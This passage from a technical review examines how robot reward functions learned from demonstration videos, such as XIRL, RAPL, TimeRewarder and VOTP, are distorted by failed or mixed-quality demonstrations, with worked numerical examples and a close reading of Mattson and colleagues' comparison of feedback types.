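Failed videos also distort the goal embedding. Suppose again that embeddings are single numbers, with successful videos ending at 1 and failed ones at 0.2. If half the videos are of each kind, the goal is g = 0.6. With κ = 1, a state in which the task is finished gets a reward of −(1 − 0.6)² = −0.16, and a state in which it has failed gets the same reward, −(0.2 − 0.6)² = −0.16.

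| Share of videos that fail | Goal g | Reward for finishing | Reward for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 10% | 0.92 | −0.006 | −0.52 |
| 25% | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 75% | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.04 |

A small share of failed demonstrations does limited damage because completing the task still earns far more reward than failing. But with any failures, the highest reward goes to a state short of completion. At 25% failures, an agent that can hold the scene at 0.8 earns more by staying there than by completing the task.

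Suppose a collection of videos is split evenly between those that deliver zero, one, two and three blocks, and the embedding equals the fraction of blocks delivered. The goal is then 0.5. Delivering all three blocks scores −0.25, the same as delivering none, while delivering one or two scores about −0.03, so the agent would learn to stop before delivering all three.

The two problems can combine. If alignment leaves the failed endings at 0.2, the goal is wrong. If alignment moves them all the way to 1, the average is correct again, but failing earns the full reward.

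The averaging problem is easier to fix, because someone can pick out a few frames that show the finished task and average only those. Mattson and colleagues gave XIRL such frames, but it still collapsed when trained on mixed-quality videos. This suggests that alignment is the more serious problem, as they suspected.

### Later rewards that keep the distance to a goal

Much of the later research has improved how XIRL represents the task but still assumes that the demonstrations succeed. Like XIRL, *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, averages the embeddings of the demonstrations' final frames to get a goal, and uses the negative distance to that goal as the reward. Its encoder receives a graph of the detected objects and the distances between them instead of raw images. The graph leaves out the robot, so the robot's appearance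 and movement cannot directly affect the reward.

The method also splits long tasks into stages at the points where the learned reward changes sharply, then trains a separate reward and policy for each stage. On four long simulated tasks, it succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, about 35 percentage points higher than the best competing learned or language-guided method and 25 points higher than a hand-designed reward with access to the simulator's internal data.

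The changes also make the method depend on successful demonstrations in another way. Because some states are close to the goal without completing the task, Protopapa and colleagues train a classifier to give a bonus for actual completion. Its positive examples are the last few per cent of frames in every demonstration, so if some videos showed failed attempts, it would learn to give the bonus for failure too. Splitting a task into stages might limit the damage, since an attempt that fails at the last stage can still show the earlier ones correctly, but the method has no step for identifying which stages a video completed.

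### Rewards without an averaged goal

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does not use a goal embedding. It trains a network to predict how far apart in time two frames of a video are. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is (v − u)/(T − 1). The reward for a step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it, so the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look like progress.

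This removes the averaging problem but keeps the assumption behind it, because dividing by the video's length makes the progress in every video add up to 1, even in a failed one. If a gripper closes on air and goes through the remaining motions, those motions still count as progress in the training targets. The paper's theoretical justification also assumes an optimal demonstrator, for whom the time left equals the distance left.

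Liu and colleagues compensate by also training on frame pairs in reverse order, with negative targets. This gives the network examples resembling lost progress without anyone having to record failures. When they removed the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two simulated tasks, pushing with a stick and putting a ball through a hoop, because the reward function scored failed grasps as partial success. Reversed videos do not cover every kind of failure. For example, reversing a video of a successful opening does not show a missed handle.

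With 100 expert videos per task, the method reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks. Its agents also received a true signal when they completed the task, so the learned reward did not have to detect completion on its own. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 videos of people with one simulated demonstration. Success rates were much higher with the combination than with either source alone, which gave low rates.

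Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, more directly criticise rewards based on time to the goal. Large collections of human video generally contain only successes, so these rewards can be high for a robot that makes the right motions without achieving anything. People also pause or switch tasks while being filmed, and each pause makes all earlier frames look further from the goal than they are.

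Their alternative predicts how points on the relevant objects will move at the next step. The robot gets a reward when the objects move in the predicted direction, regardless of how its arm moves. In one attempt to open a microwave, the robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway. VIP, a 2022 method that measures distance to a goal image, still rewarded it. The motion-based reward was zero because the microwave had not moved.

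The motion-based reward also outperformed VIP in training on a physical robot. The robot began with a policy that opened the microwave in 45% of attempts. After 100 practice episodes, the success rate was 76.7% with the motion-based reward and 23.3% with VIP. These rates are averages of three training runs that varied a lot, but the motion-based reward also did better on folding a cloth and wiping a counter.

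A failed training video would probably do less harm here than in XIRL, because each step contributes its own prediction and a fault in one step need not affect the rest of the video. Verghese and Atkeson did not test this. They retrieved videos by task label, and their method cannot distinguish successful videos from failed ones.

Following objects closely can also make a method depend on a single video being successful. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, rebuild the scene of a human video in simulation and reward the robot for moving the objects as the person did. This needs no averaged goal or robot demonstrations, but because the task is defined by the objects' path, the robot would also be rewarded for repeating the person's mistakes, such as dropping a cup.

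Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, instead reward an agent according to how well a model trained on videos of fully trained agents predicts each next frame of the agent's video. Before computing the reward, they translate images of the agent into the demonstrator's appearance, for example from grey to orange. The reward measures resemblance to the training videos, so with mixed-quality videos it would favour common behaviour over good behaviour, the weakness that Kim and colleagues identified in maximum-likelihood fitting.

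### Allowing frames to have no match

A more direct repair for the alignment problem is to let some frames go unmatched. Liu and Song (2026), in *BATCH*, do this for videos of people and robots. They replace the single soft nearest neighbour with several candidates, because a task can pass through similar states more than once and an average of two good matches may resemble neither. A second output of the network gives each frame a relevance weight b between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

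b × ℓ + (1 − b) / ℓ

where ℓ is the frame's cycle-consistency loss. When b is near 1, training lowers ℓ as usual. When b is near 0, training raises it, so a frame without a counterpart no longer has to resemble something in the other video.

This could in principle stop failed endings from moving towards successful ones. Liu and Song designed it for a different problem, where parts of a human video match nothing the robot does. They also use the matches to train a policy directly instead of computing a reward. On two real manipulation tasks, their complete method improved performance in unfamiliar scenes by 45% on average over training on human and robot data without alignment. Nobody appears to have tested the relevance weight on a mixture of successful and failed attempts. It might not help if many videos fail in the same way, because their endings would match each other and keep a high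 weight.

### Learning from failures on purpose

A few recent methods use failed attempts, but they require the failed attempts to be identified. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) teaches a simulated humanoid from one failed human video by keeping only the motion before the failure. It assumes that the early part of a failed attempt still shows what the person intended. This is also true of the half-finished videos that mislead XIRL, but unlike XIRL, *Track-and-Complete* treats the ending as a mistake.

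*Learning from Failure* (2026) starts from a robot's own failed runs. It uses models trained on human videos to propose other actions at the points where the robot failed and to estimate the results of those actions. The quality of the human videos still matters because they supply examples of how actions lead to completion.

Training data that include failures are becoming more common. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that large collections of robot demonstrations consist mostly of successes, so they contain few examples of the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour. It lists newer collections that include failures, such as RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 failed attempts labelled by cause. Another survey, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), describes Robometer, a reward model trained on failed and suboptimal behaviour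 as well as successes. Robometer combines predictions of progress within a video with comparisons between whole attempts, so the final frame of a failed video need not count as the goal.

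## Experiments in which human comparisons train the representation

XIRL's encoder learns from videos alone, so it keeps whatever helps to match their frames, which may not be what the user cares about. T-REX learns from people's judgements, but its network has to learn from the same judgements both which features of an image matter and how much each is worth. Several later methods separate these tasks by first training the encoder on people's comparisons, then getting the reward either from a second round of feedback or from a formula that needs no further fitting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore separately classifies some kinds of feedback as training a representation instead of a reward.

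### Asking which attempts are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most similar. Suppose the arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it. Two movements take different paths but stay far from the laptop, and a third follows the first path for a while, then passes over the laptop. Someone worried about spills will pair the first two, which shows that distance from the laptop matters and the exact path does not.

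An encoder turns each whole movement into a vector, and d is the squared distance between two vectors. If the person pairs P with Q and leaves out N, the training penalty is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

The loss falls to zero once N is at least α further from both P and Q than P and Q are from each other. Bobu and colleagues then freeze the encoder, collect ordinary preference labels and fit a small reward network on top of it with the Bradley–Terry model.

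People don't have to judge which movement is good, so poor attempts are as useful as successful ones. The same encoder can also work for people with different preferences, or for one person whose preferences change, such as someone who wants a full mug kept away from the laptop but a nearly empty one kept close to it.

In simulation, the person judged similarity by four features, such as the arm's distance from the laptop. With 1,000 queries, rewards built on SIRL's encoder predicted new preferences better than rewards built on an encoder trained to reconstruct its input, encoders trained on the same number of preference labels, or a random, untrained encoder. With only 100 queries on the simulated arm, SIRL did no better than chance unless its encoder was first trained in some other way. The untrained encoder often beat those trained on preference labels, probably because the labels had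 taught them features that only happened to go with the preferred movements.

A study with ten people, who each answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference queries, found a smaller benefit. The encoder trained on everyone's similarity answers was twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features that mattered, and it gave more accurate rewards. It also helped with a person whose own similarity answers were left out of the training. However, Bobu and colleagues had described the two features to the participants beforehand, so the study does not show that people's own sense of similarity would have revealed them. Some participants also struggled when two movements matched on one feature but not the other, so their similarity answers may have depended on their preferences.

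### Ranking three videos by preference

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, ask people to rank three videos from best to worst. Their method is called RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), and it rests on a definition of representation alignment in terms of triplets. For an encoder φ, consider every triplet of videos (i, j, k) for which

d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))

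so that j is closer to i than k is. The set of all such triplets describes which videos the encoder treats as alike. A person's mental representation has a set of its own, and the robot's encoder is aligned to the extent that the two sets agree.

Nobody can observe the person's set, which is also infinite, so RAPL estimates it from rankings. If a person ranks i above j and j above k, RAPL assumes that j is closer to i than k is. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to distances instead of returns:

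P(ranking) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

If the best video is at a distance of 1 from the second and 3 from the third, the model gives the ranking a probability of 88%. Training changes the encoder to make the observed rankings more probable.

Similarity queries and rankings give an encoder different information. If three block-pushing videos show three blocks, one block and no blocks delivered, a person asked which two are most alike would probably pair the last two. The same person would rank the one-block video second, and RAPL would then move it closer to the three-block video than the no-block video is. An encoder that counted the blocks would satisfy both answers. SIRL's similarity answers don't indicate which end of the scale is good, so SIRL needs preference labels later. RAPL's rankings already contain that information, but the resulting encoder is suited to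 one person's preferences for one task.

### Optimal transport as a distance between videos

RAPL needs a distance between whole videos that may run at different speeds, and it uses *optimal transport*, the cheapest way of moving one set of weights onto another. Each frame of a video with T frames carries a weight of 1/T. A *coupling* μ specifies how much weight moves from frame t of one video to frame s of the other, and it has to use up all the weight on both sides. Moving weight costs c(t, s), the distance between the two frames' embeddings. If μ* is the cheapest coupling, the distance between the videos is

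d = Σₜ Σₛ c(t, s) μ*(t, s)

The reward for frame t of the robot's attempt is its share of this cost, with a minus sign, measured against a video of an expert:

r(t) = −Σₛ c(t, s) μ*(t, s)

Suppose again that embeddings are single numbers, and let the cost be the squared difference. The expert's frames are at 0, 2 and 4. The robot gets halfway, with frames at 0, 1 and 2.

| Robot's frame | Weight moved to expert's 0 | Weight moved to expert's 2 | Weight moved to expert's 4 | Reward |
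|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1.33 |

The robot's last frame looks exactly like the expert's middle frame, but some robot frame must be matched to the expert's final frame, and using the last one adds the least distance. The total distance is 1.67. A robot that completes the task with frames at 0, 3 and 4 has a distance of only 0.33. The coupling depends on the whole attempt, so the algorithm can calculate these rewards only after the attempt ends. In practice, Tian and colleagues solve a slightly smoothed version of the problem, which is much faster.

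Transport ignores order. An attempt that runs backwards, with frames at 4, 2 and 0, matches the expert's frames perfectly and gets the full reward. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed this out and added information about order to the reward. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) cites RAPL among the methods that use transport in this way. The weakness probably matters most in tasks with several steps, where doing the right things in the wrong order can ruin the result.

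A recent alternative, *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026), scores order directly by estimating the probability that the robot has passed through all the expert's earlier frames in order and is now at the last one. If the probability of being at an expert's frame is exp(−distance), the backwards attempt never scores above 0.02, while an attempt in the correct order ends at 1. The method uses these scores to label pairs of clips from a robot's own runs without a human judge, but the scores still depend on a small set of expert demonstrations.

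### Why rewards for progress credit disliked behaviour

Tian and colleagues designed RAPL for users who care how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. In their grouping task, the user wants two objects pushed to a goal together. The true reward is the negative sum of the distance from the goal to the farther object and the distance between the objects.

| Situation | Total distance left to the goal | User's reward |
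|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | −4 |
| One object pushed all the way, the other left behind | 4 | −8 |
| Both objects pushed halfway together | 4 | −2 |

A reward that measures progress by the remaining distance scores the last two rows equally, but the user considers leaving an object behind worse than doing nothing.

An encoder trained by temporal cycle-consistency can fail in the same way. Distance to the goal is enough to match frames across videos, so the encoder can leave out how far apart the objects are, even if every training video shows them moving together. Tian and colleagues also tested a task in which the robot had to avoid an off-limits zone. The cycle-consistency reward was high for a robot that crossed the zone on its way to the goal, because the scene looked increasingly like the finished task.

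Without the grouping preference, when only progress counted, RAPL with 150 rankings had about the same final success rate as cycle-consistency with 500 demonstrations. So, at least in that task, learning preferences did not make RAPL worse at learning what counts as progress.

### RAPL in simulation

For each task, a simulated person ranked 150 triplets of videos according to the true reward. Tian and colleagues chose videos whose rewards were spread roughly evenly from poor to good. They started from an image network trained on photographs and adjusted only its last layer. Ten expert videos then defined the transport reward, and an agent learned from that reward with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Zakka and colleagues used.

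In the X-MAGICAL world, RAPL's agents succeeded about 80% of the time on the avoiding task and about 60% on the grouping task, roughly as often as agents trained on the true reward. A network that learned to score images directly from the same rankings, as T-REX does, did nearly as well in this simple world.

The methods' success rates diverged in a more realistic simulation, where a Franka robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward, while the alternatives reached roughly 10% at most with the same amount of training. Most of the alternatives used the same transport reward and expert videos as RAPL but a different encoder, trained for example on photographs, on video of human activity or by cycle-consistency, so their lower success comes from the encoder.

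The comparison with direct reward learning is less controlled because RAPL also had ten expert videos, which the direct method did not use. Even so, doubling the number of rankings given to the direct method to 300 improved it only slightly. Its scores depended heavily on the robot arm and background in the image, whereas RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal.

RAPL's success rate fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. In a cluttered version of the task, with objects whose colours were irrelevant to the user, it succeeded about 65% of the time with 150 rankings, and the alternatives again succeeded about 10% of the time or less.

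Tian and colleagues also trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm and used the resulting reward to train a Kuka arm, which has a different shape. The Kuka agent succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward, while agents using the other learned rewards hardly ever succeeded. However, the average rank correlation between RAPL's reward and the true reward within a video was lower on the Kuka (0.47) than on the Franka (0.59). In the block-pushing world, an encoder trained on the short stick led to about 80% success with the medium stick, compared with 60% for the short stick. The medium stick is better at keeping objects together, and the learned reward allowed the agent to use that advantage.

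### Twenty real rankings

These experiments used a simulated judge that never made mistakes, but in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people ranked videos of a physical Franka arm. The arm had to pick up a cup by its handle, lift a bag of crisps by its edge without crushing it, and take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, an initial policy learned from 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing the task, and it often finished in a way the user disliked.

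RAPL then trained its encoder on 20 human rankings of the policy's attempts and used the transport reward to rank 200 further pairs automatically. Direct preference optimisation fine-tuned the policy on these pairs by making preferred actions more probable and rejected ones less so, without practice in a simulator. Collecting 200 human rankings for one task took about a day, so the automatic rankings saved considerable effort.

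The table shows how often the user approved of the robot's behaviour in 15 trials per task.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 rankings made by hand, no learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL clearly improved on the initial policy and on direct reward learning from the same 20 rankings. On the cup and the bag, its results differed from those of the hand-made rankings by one or two trials, which could be chance. On the fork, the hand-made rankings worked better. An encoder trained by cycle-consistency, with no human rankings, reached 0.6 on the bag but 0.4 on the cup and 0.1 on the fork.

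### Learning the dynamics before asking for preferences

An encoder can also learn a good deal before anyone gives feedback. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) presents REED, a method that trains the encoder on the agent's own experience to predict the embedding of the next state from a state and an action. REED repeats this training before each round of preference queries, and a single linear layer on top of the encoder then learns the reward from the labels. The agent's experience provides far more data than people's labels do, and actions with similar results should get similar embeddings, so a label for one also informs the reward for the other.

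Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm that Muslimani and Taylor also built on, and tested it with simulated judges. They measured each agent's average return over training as a percentage of the return earned by an agent trained on the true reward. With 50 labels on a walking task, REED raised this from 21% to 66%. PEBBLE alone reached 74% with 500 labels. On a four-legged walking task with 50 labels, the return rose from 38% to 65% in the results table, although the paper's abstract gives 83%. On a running task, it rose from 35% to between 63% and 70%, below the 86% that PEBBLE reached with 500 labels.

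Randomly altering the images, a common alternative source of extra training signal, made almost no difference on the walking task with 50 labels. REED's gain therefore seems to come from learning the dynamics, not simply from extra training. The gain was smaller in object manipulation, where successive states look almost the same. One of REED's two variants failed there because it gave every state the same embedding.

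Dynamics describe what an action does, which is the same for every user, so preference labels are still needed to learn what matters. REED also needs recorded actions and the agent's own practice, so it cannot learn from videos of another body. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also trains the encoder without labels, on trajectories from many users. It then freezes the encoder and fits a separate reward for each group of users, because no single user gives enough labels to train a whole network.

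### When the reference videos are not good

RAPL's simulated judge ranked both good and poor videos, but the ten videos that define the reward must all be good, because the reward measures resemblance to them. The algorithm calculates each attempt's reward against the closest of the ten. If one of them shows a robot stopping halfway, an attempt that stops in the same way is at a distance of 0 and gets the same reward as a perfect one. One failed video in ten affects XIRL less, because XIRL averages the goal across videos and the average shifts only slightly.

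Tian and colleagues define the reference videos as preferred ones from the ranked collection, so the rankings can help choose them. However, a ranking is relative, so the top-ranked video will still be poor if all the attempts were poor. It is also uncertain whether the encoder works well on mixed-quality data. Mattson and colleagues found that triplets did poorly on such videos, though they used a plain distance to a goal instead of optimal transport.

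Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do without reference videos. Their method, VOTP, uses a video model trained on recordings of human activity and leaves it unchanged. Transport matches short clips with other clips, instead of frames with frames, to spread a few human labels over thousands of unlabelled pairs. Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B, and each clip carries a weight of 0.5. If an unlabelled clip X sends 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B, and clip Y does the reverse, then X is probably the better one. VOTP measures the strength of this evidence as

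(0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.6

where 1 would be a perfect match. It discards weak labels and trains an ordinary reward network on the rest.

With ten labels per task, VOTP's agents succeeded in 68% of attempts on four simulated manipulation tasks. Agents whose reward came from the ten labels alone succeeded in 31%, and agents with the true reward succeeded in 71%. The robot tests used 50 demonstrations per task, half of them failures. A person gave five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer.

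| Method | Banana, successes in 10 | Drawer, successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2 | 4 |
| Reward from the human labels only | 5 | 5 |
| VOTP | 8 | 7 |

In a failed attempt at the banana task, the reward from human labels alone was high for part of the failure, whereas VOTP's reward stayed low. VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for human labels alone, but the sample is too small to be sure of the advantage. All the robot clips came from one arm, so the experiment did not test whether the labels would carry over to a different body.

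## A controlled comparison of feedback types on mixed-quality videos

T-REX, XIRL and RAPL come from separate studies with different tasks and data, so their scores are hard to compare. Mattson and colleagues tested methods closely related to all three on one collection of mixed-quality videos showing several bodies, to find out which kind of feedback produces a reward that also works for a body not shown in the videos.

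### The videos and the test

Mattson and colleagues used the block-pushing world, with three sticks and a gripper as the bodies. For each body, they trained an agent on the ground-truth reward and then made its actions increasingly random, much as D-REX does. This gave 600 attempts per body, 200 for training and 400 for testing, with each possible number of delivered blocks equally common. The failures therefore come from random actions. The study does not cover systematic errors, such as always pushing blocks into the wrong corner, which are the hardest to correct.

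The reward networks learned from 600 videos of the long stick, the short stick and the gripper. An agent with the medium stick then trained on each learned reward for 250,000 steps using soft actor-critic. Every 5,000 steps, Mattson and colleagues ran 50 test attempts and recorded the average total true reward. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

The medium stick is a fairly easy new body to test on because its length lies between those of two sticks in the training videos. Earlier, Zakka and colleagues held out each of the four bodies in turn. The seeds also capture only random variation in the agent's practice. The paper does not mention retraining the reward networks, so one unusually good or bad network could have shifted a method's result.

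Several of the methods need information about what the finished task looks like, which Mattson and colleagues supplied as a set of images. A user could stage these images separately or take them from attempts that eventually succeed.

### Rewards fitted directly to comparisons

The simplest method is X-RLHF (cross-embodiment reinforcement learning from human feedback). Like T-REX, it fits a reward network to comparisons, but it compares whole videos instead of clips, and the two videos can show different bodies. It needs no images of the finished task.

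X-RLHF received 5,000 preference labels from a program that marked the video with the higher average true reward per step as preferred. Mattson and colleagues chose the average over the total because the long stick finishes sooner, so its videos are shorter.

The Bradley–Terry formula in the paper, however, sums scores over a whole video. Suppose a long-stick attempt lasts 48 steps and averages a true reward of 0.5 per step, while a gripper attempt lasts 111 steps and averages 0.4. The label favours the long stick, but its true rewards total 24, against about 44 for the gripper. If training follows the printed formula, the true reward would predict this label wrongly, and the network has to learn a slightly different reward.

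Mattson and colleagues also tried to combine comparisons with XIRL's form of reward. Their method, XPrefs, trains an encoder φ on the same kind of labels but, like XIRL, scores a state by its negative squared distance from the goal embedding g. Because g depends on the encoder, it changes as the encoder trains. Recalculating g every 4, 8, 400 or 1,000 steps made training unstable. With 1,000 steps between updates, the loss jumped each time g changed. Training became stable only when they fixed g at the start.

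A fixed g does not affect which scores XPrefs can learn, because the encoder can learn any function, including φ(s) = φ′(s) + g for any φ′, which makes the score −‖φ′(s)‖². XPrefs is therefore X-RLHF with scores that cannot rise above zero. This limit restricts the reward very little, since any reward with a maximum of c equals c minus some non-negative amount, which the squared length of an embedding can represent. The constant c cancels when the two videos have the same number of frames, but not when their lengths differ.

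The experimental results were consistent with the argument. Agents trained with XPrefs did about as well as agents trained with X-RLHF, and replacing g with zero made no noticeable difference. A goal embedding can add information only if something besides the preference labels determines how the encoder places states around it.

### Triplets, buckets and a goal classifier

XTriplets follows RAPL in training the encoder on rankings of three videos. It then freezes the encoder and computes g, so the goal no longer moves during training. It replaces RAPL's optimal transport with Euclidean distance, both to compare videos and to measure a state's distance from the goal. Training ran for 4,000 iterations with 32 triplets each, for a total of 128,000 rankings, compared with 150 for RAPL.

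XIRL-Buckets keeps XIRL's temporal cycle-consistency training but sorts the videos into buckets by human quality ratings and aligns each video only with others in its bucket. The encoder is therefore not trained to match the end of an attempt that delivered one block with the end of an attempt that delivered three. Mattson and colleagues simulated the ratings with the true reward, which gave 18 buckets of 32 videos, or 576 of the 600 videos.

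The method does not use the order of its rating buckets, so the encoder would learn the same thing if someone shuffled the bucket numbers. The distinction between good and bad comes only from the images of the finished task.

The last method trains a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from frames of the mixed-quality videos. The reward is the probability the classifier assigns to "finished". A quarter of the videos show all three blocks being delivered, so some of the frames it learns to label as unfinished probably show a finished task.

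### How well the agents did

Mattson and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

| Reward | Training data | Result with the medium stick |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos | 200 successes per body | Best: delivers all three blocks quickly and consistently |
| True reward | None | Good, but below XIRL on successful videos |
| X-RLHF | Mixed videos, 5,000 comparisons | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos |
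| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed videos, about 600 ratings | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | Mixed videos, 128,000 rankings of three | Poor |
| Goal classifier | Mixed videos, no quality labels | Poor |
| XIRL, mixed videos | Mixed videos, no quality labels | Fails to get even one block close to the zone |

The paper is inconsistent about XTriplets. One passage reports that it performs similarly to the goal classifier, and another that it far outperforms both the classifier and XIRL on mixed videos. The summary under the learning curves lists it among the failures, which fits the first passage better.

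XIRL's collapse on mixed videos must come from its encoder, which learned to place failed endings close to successful ones. Having fewer videos cannot explain the collapse, because XIRL had 200 per body in both conditions. A goal averaged over failed endings cannot explain it either, because XIRL on mixed videos computed its goal from images of the finished task. Performance also recovers with XIRL-Buckets, which changes only which videos the encoder aligns.

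X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets show that feedback on quality can make mixed-quality videos useful for a new body, but neither matched XIRL trained on successful videos. Agents trained with X-RLHF tended to push as many blocks as they could into the zone at once and seldom went back for the rest.

The study doesn't test the most obvious alternative, which is to train only on the successful videos. About 50 of the 200 training videos per body deliver all three blocks. Picking them out takes one yes-or-no judgement per video, which is easier than grading quality, and anyone who can supply images of the finished task can do it. XIRL trained on only the roughly 150 successful videos might do better than any of the methods that use the failures, or it might have too little data. Without this comparison, the results show that quality labels make a mixed collection usable, but not that the failed attempts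 contributed anything.

### Why triplets failed here and worked in RAPL

Mattson and colleagues were surprised that XTriplets failed, because Tian and colleagues had reported strong results for RAPL in the same block-pushing world. Mattson's group suggests the mixed-quality data and the Euclidean distance as possible causes.

Mixed quality alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Tian and colleagues also trained on videos whose rewards ranged evenly from poor to good. A shortage of labels is even less likely, since XTriplets had over 800 times as many rankings.

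The training set mixes several bodies, whereas RAPL's encoder learned from one body at a time and then transferred well, for instance from the short stick to the gripper in the task with an off-limits zone. An encoder trained on several bodies might learn to favor long sticks, since the long stick earns reward faster and its videos tend to rank higher. But X-RLHF learned from the same bodies and did well, even though it could have developed the same bias. Mixed bodies could therefore explain the failure only in combination with something specific to triplets.

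The formula in the paper is another candidate. For three videos ranked i, j, k from best to worst, RAPL compares the distance from i to j with the distance from i to k. Mattson and colleagues print

P(ranking) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(j, k)))

where the second distance runs from the middle video to the worst one. To see the effect, suppose an encoder represents each video by the number of blocks it delivers, which would be a good basis for a reward. The table gives the probability of the correct ranking under each formula.

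| Blocks delivered by the three videos | RAPL's formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3, 2, 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 50% |

RAPL's formula supports this block-counting encoder on every triplet. The printed formula treats it as no better than chance on two triplets and as wrong on a third. The printed formula would give a better score to an encoder that places the good videos close together, such as one that puts zero, one, two and three blocks at 0, 4, 6 and 7. If the reward is the negative squared distance from the goal, the first block would then earn 82% of the possible improvement and the last only 2%, so the agent would have little reason to finish. With the block-counting encoder, the last block earns 11%.

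The formula may be misprinted. In the accompanying text, the best video is the anchor, as in RAPL, and the paper also has an obvious error in the X-RLHF loss, whose two halves are printed identically. If the code follows the text, the printed formula doesn't explain the results.

The choice of distance matters whichever formula the code uses. Euclidean distance needs a rule for pairing the frames of two videos, and the paper does not explain how it handles videos of different lengths. Optimal transport needs no such rule, even when the lengths differ, but it ignores the order of events. For example, if one attempt has frames embedded at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and another has them at 0, 3, 1 and 4 because the agent turned back to fetch a block, the squared frame-by-frame differences add up to 8, while the transport distance is 0. If attempts progress steadily along a single scale, however, transport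 pairs the frames in order, so the two distances agree for videos of equal length.

RAPL and XTriplets also differ in how they compute rewards from the encoder. RAPL uses the same transport distance for training and reward, whereas XTriplets trains on distances between whole videos but rewards the agent based on the distance between one frame and the goal. XTriplets' training doesn't require a frame halfway through a good attempt to be closer to the goal than a frame at the start.

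The rankings also came from different kinds of true reward. Tian and colleagues' simulated judge used distances between the objects and the goal, so it could order two failed attempts by how close they came. The fraction of blocks in the zone, by contrast, is zero for the quarter of videos in which no block is delivered. About 16% of random triplets contain at least two such videos, whose order is then arbitrary. Ties affect only about 6% of random pairs, so they would hurt X-RLHF less.

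Separating these explanations would take experiments that change one element at a time, and Mattson and colleagues recommend starting with optimal transport. Until those experiments are done, their result is evidence against one particular way of using triplets and only weak evidence against RAPL.

### What the labels would cost

Because a program produced the labels, the methods could use very different numbers of them. The last column of the table gives a rough sense of scale. It uses a rate of about 200 a day for every kind of label, which is how fast Tian and colleagues collected rankings on a physical robot.

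| Method | Labels | Videos to watch | Days at 200 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL-Buckets | 600 ratings | 600 | 3 |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 | 25 |
| XTriplets | 128,000 rankings of three | 384,000 | 640 |

People can be much faster. In a user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), choosing one of two options took 2.8 seconds on average. At that speed, 5,000 comparisons would take about four hours, but those participants were not judging robot videos, which take time to watch. The same paper counts a ranking of k items as k times the effort of one comparison, so by that measure the triplets take 77 times as much effort as the comparisons.

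Mattson and colleagues consider it promising that XIRL-Buckets came close to X-RLHF with about an eighth as many labels, but it is less clear whether a rating takes less effort than a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that researchers favour comparisons because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) says that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, but it refers to a simple thumbs up or thumbs down. Sorting videos into 18 equal buckets requires much finer judgement. Mattson and colleagues mention a five-point scale as a realistic version but did not test one. Four grades, one for each possible number of delivered blocks, might be enough, since videos within a grade would have similar endings.

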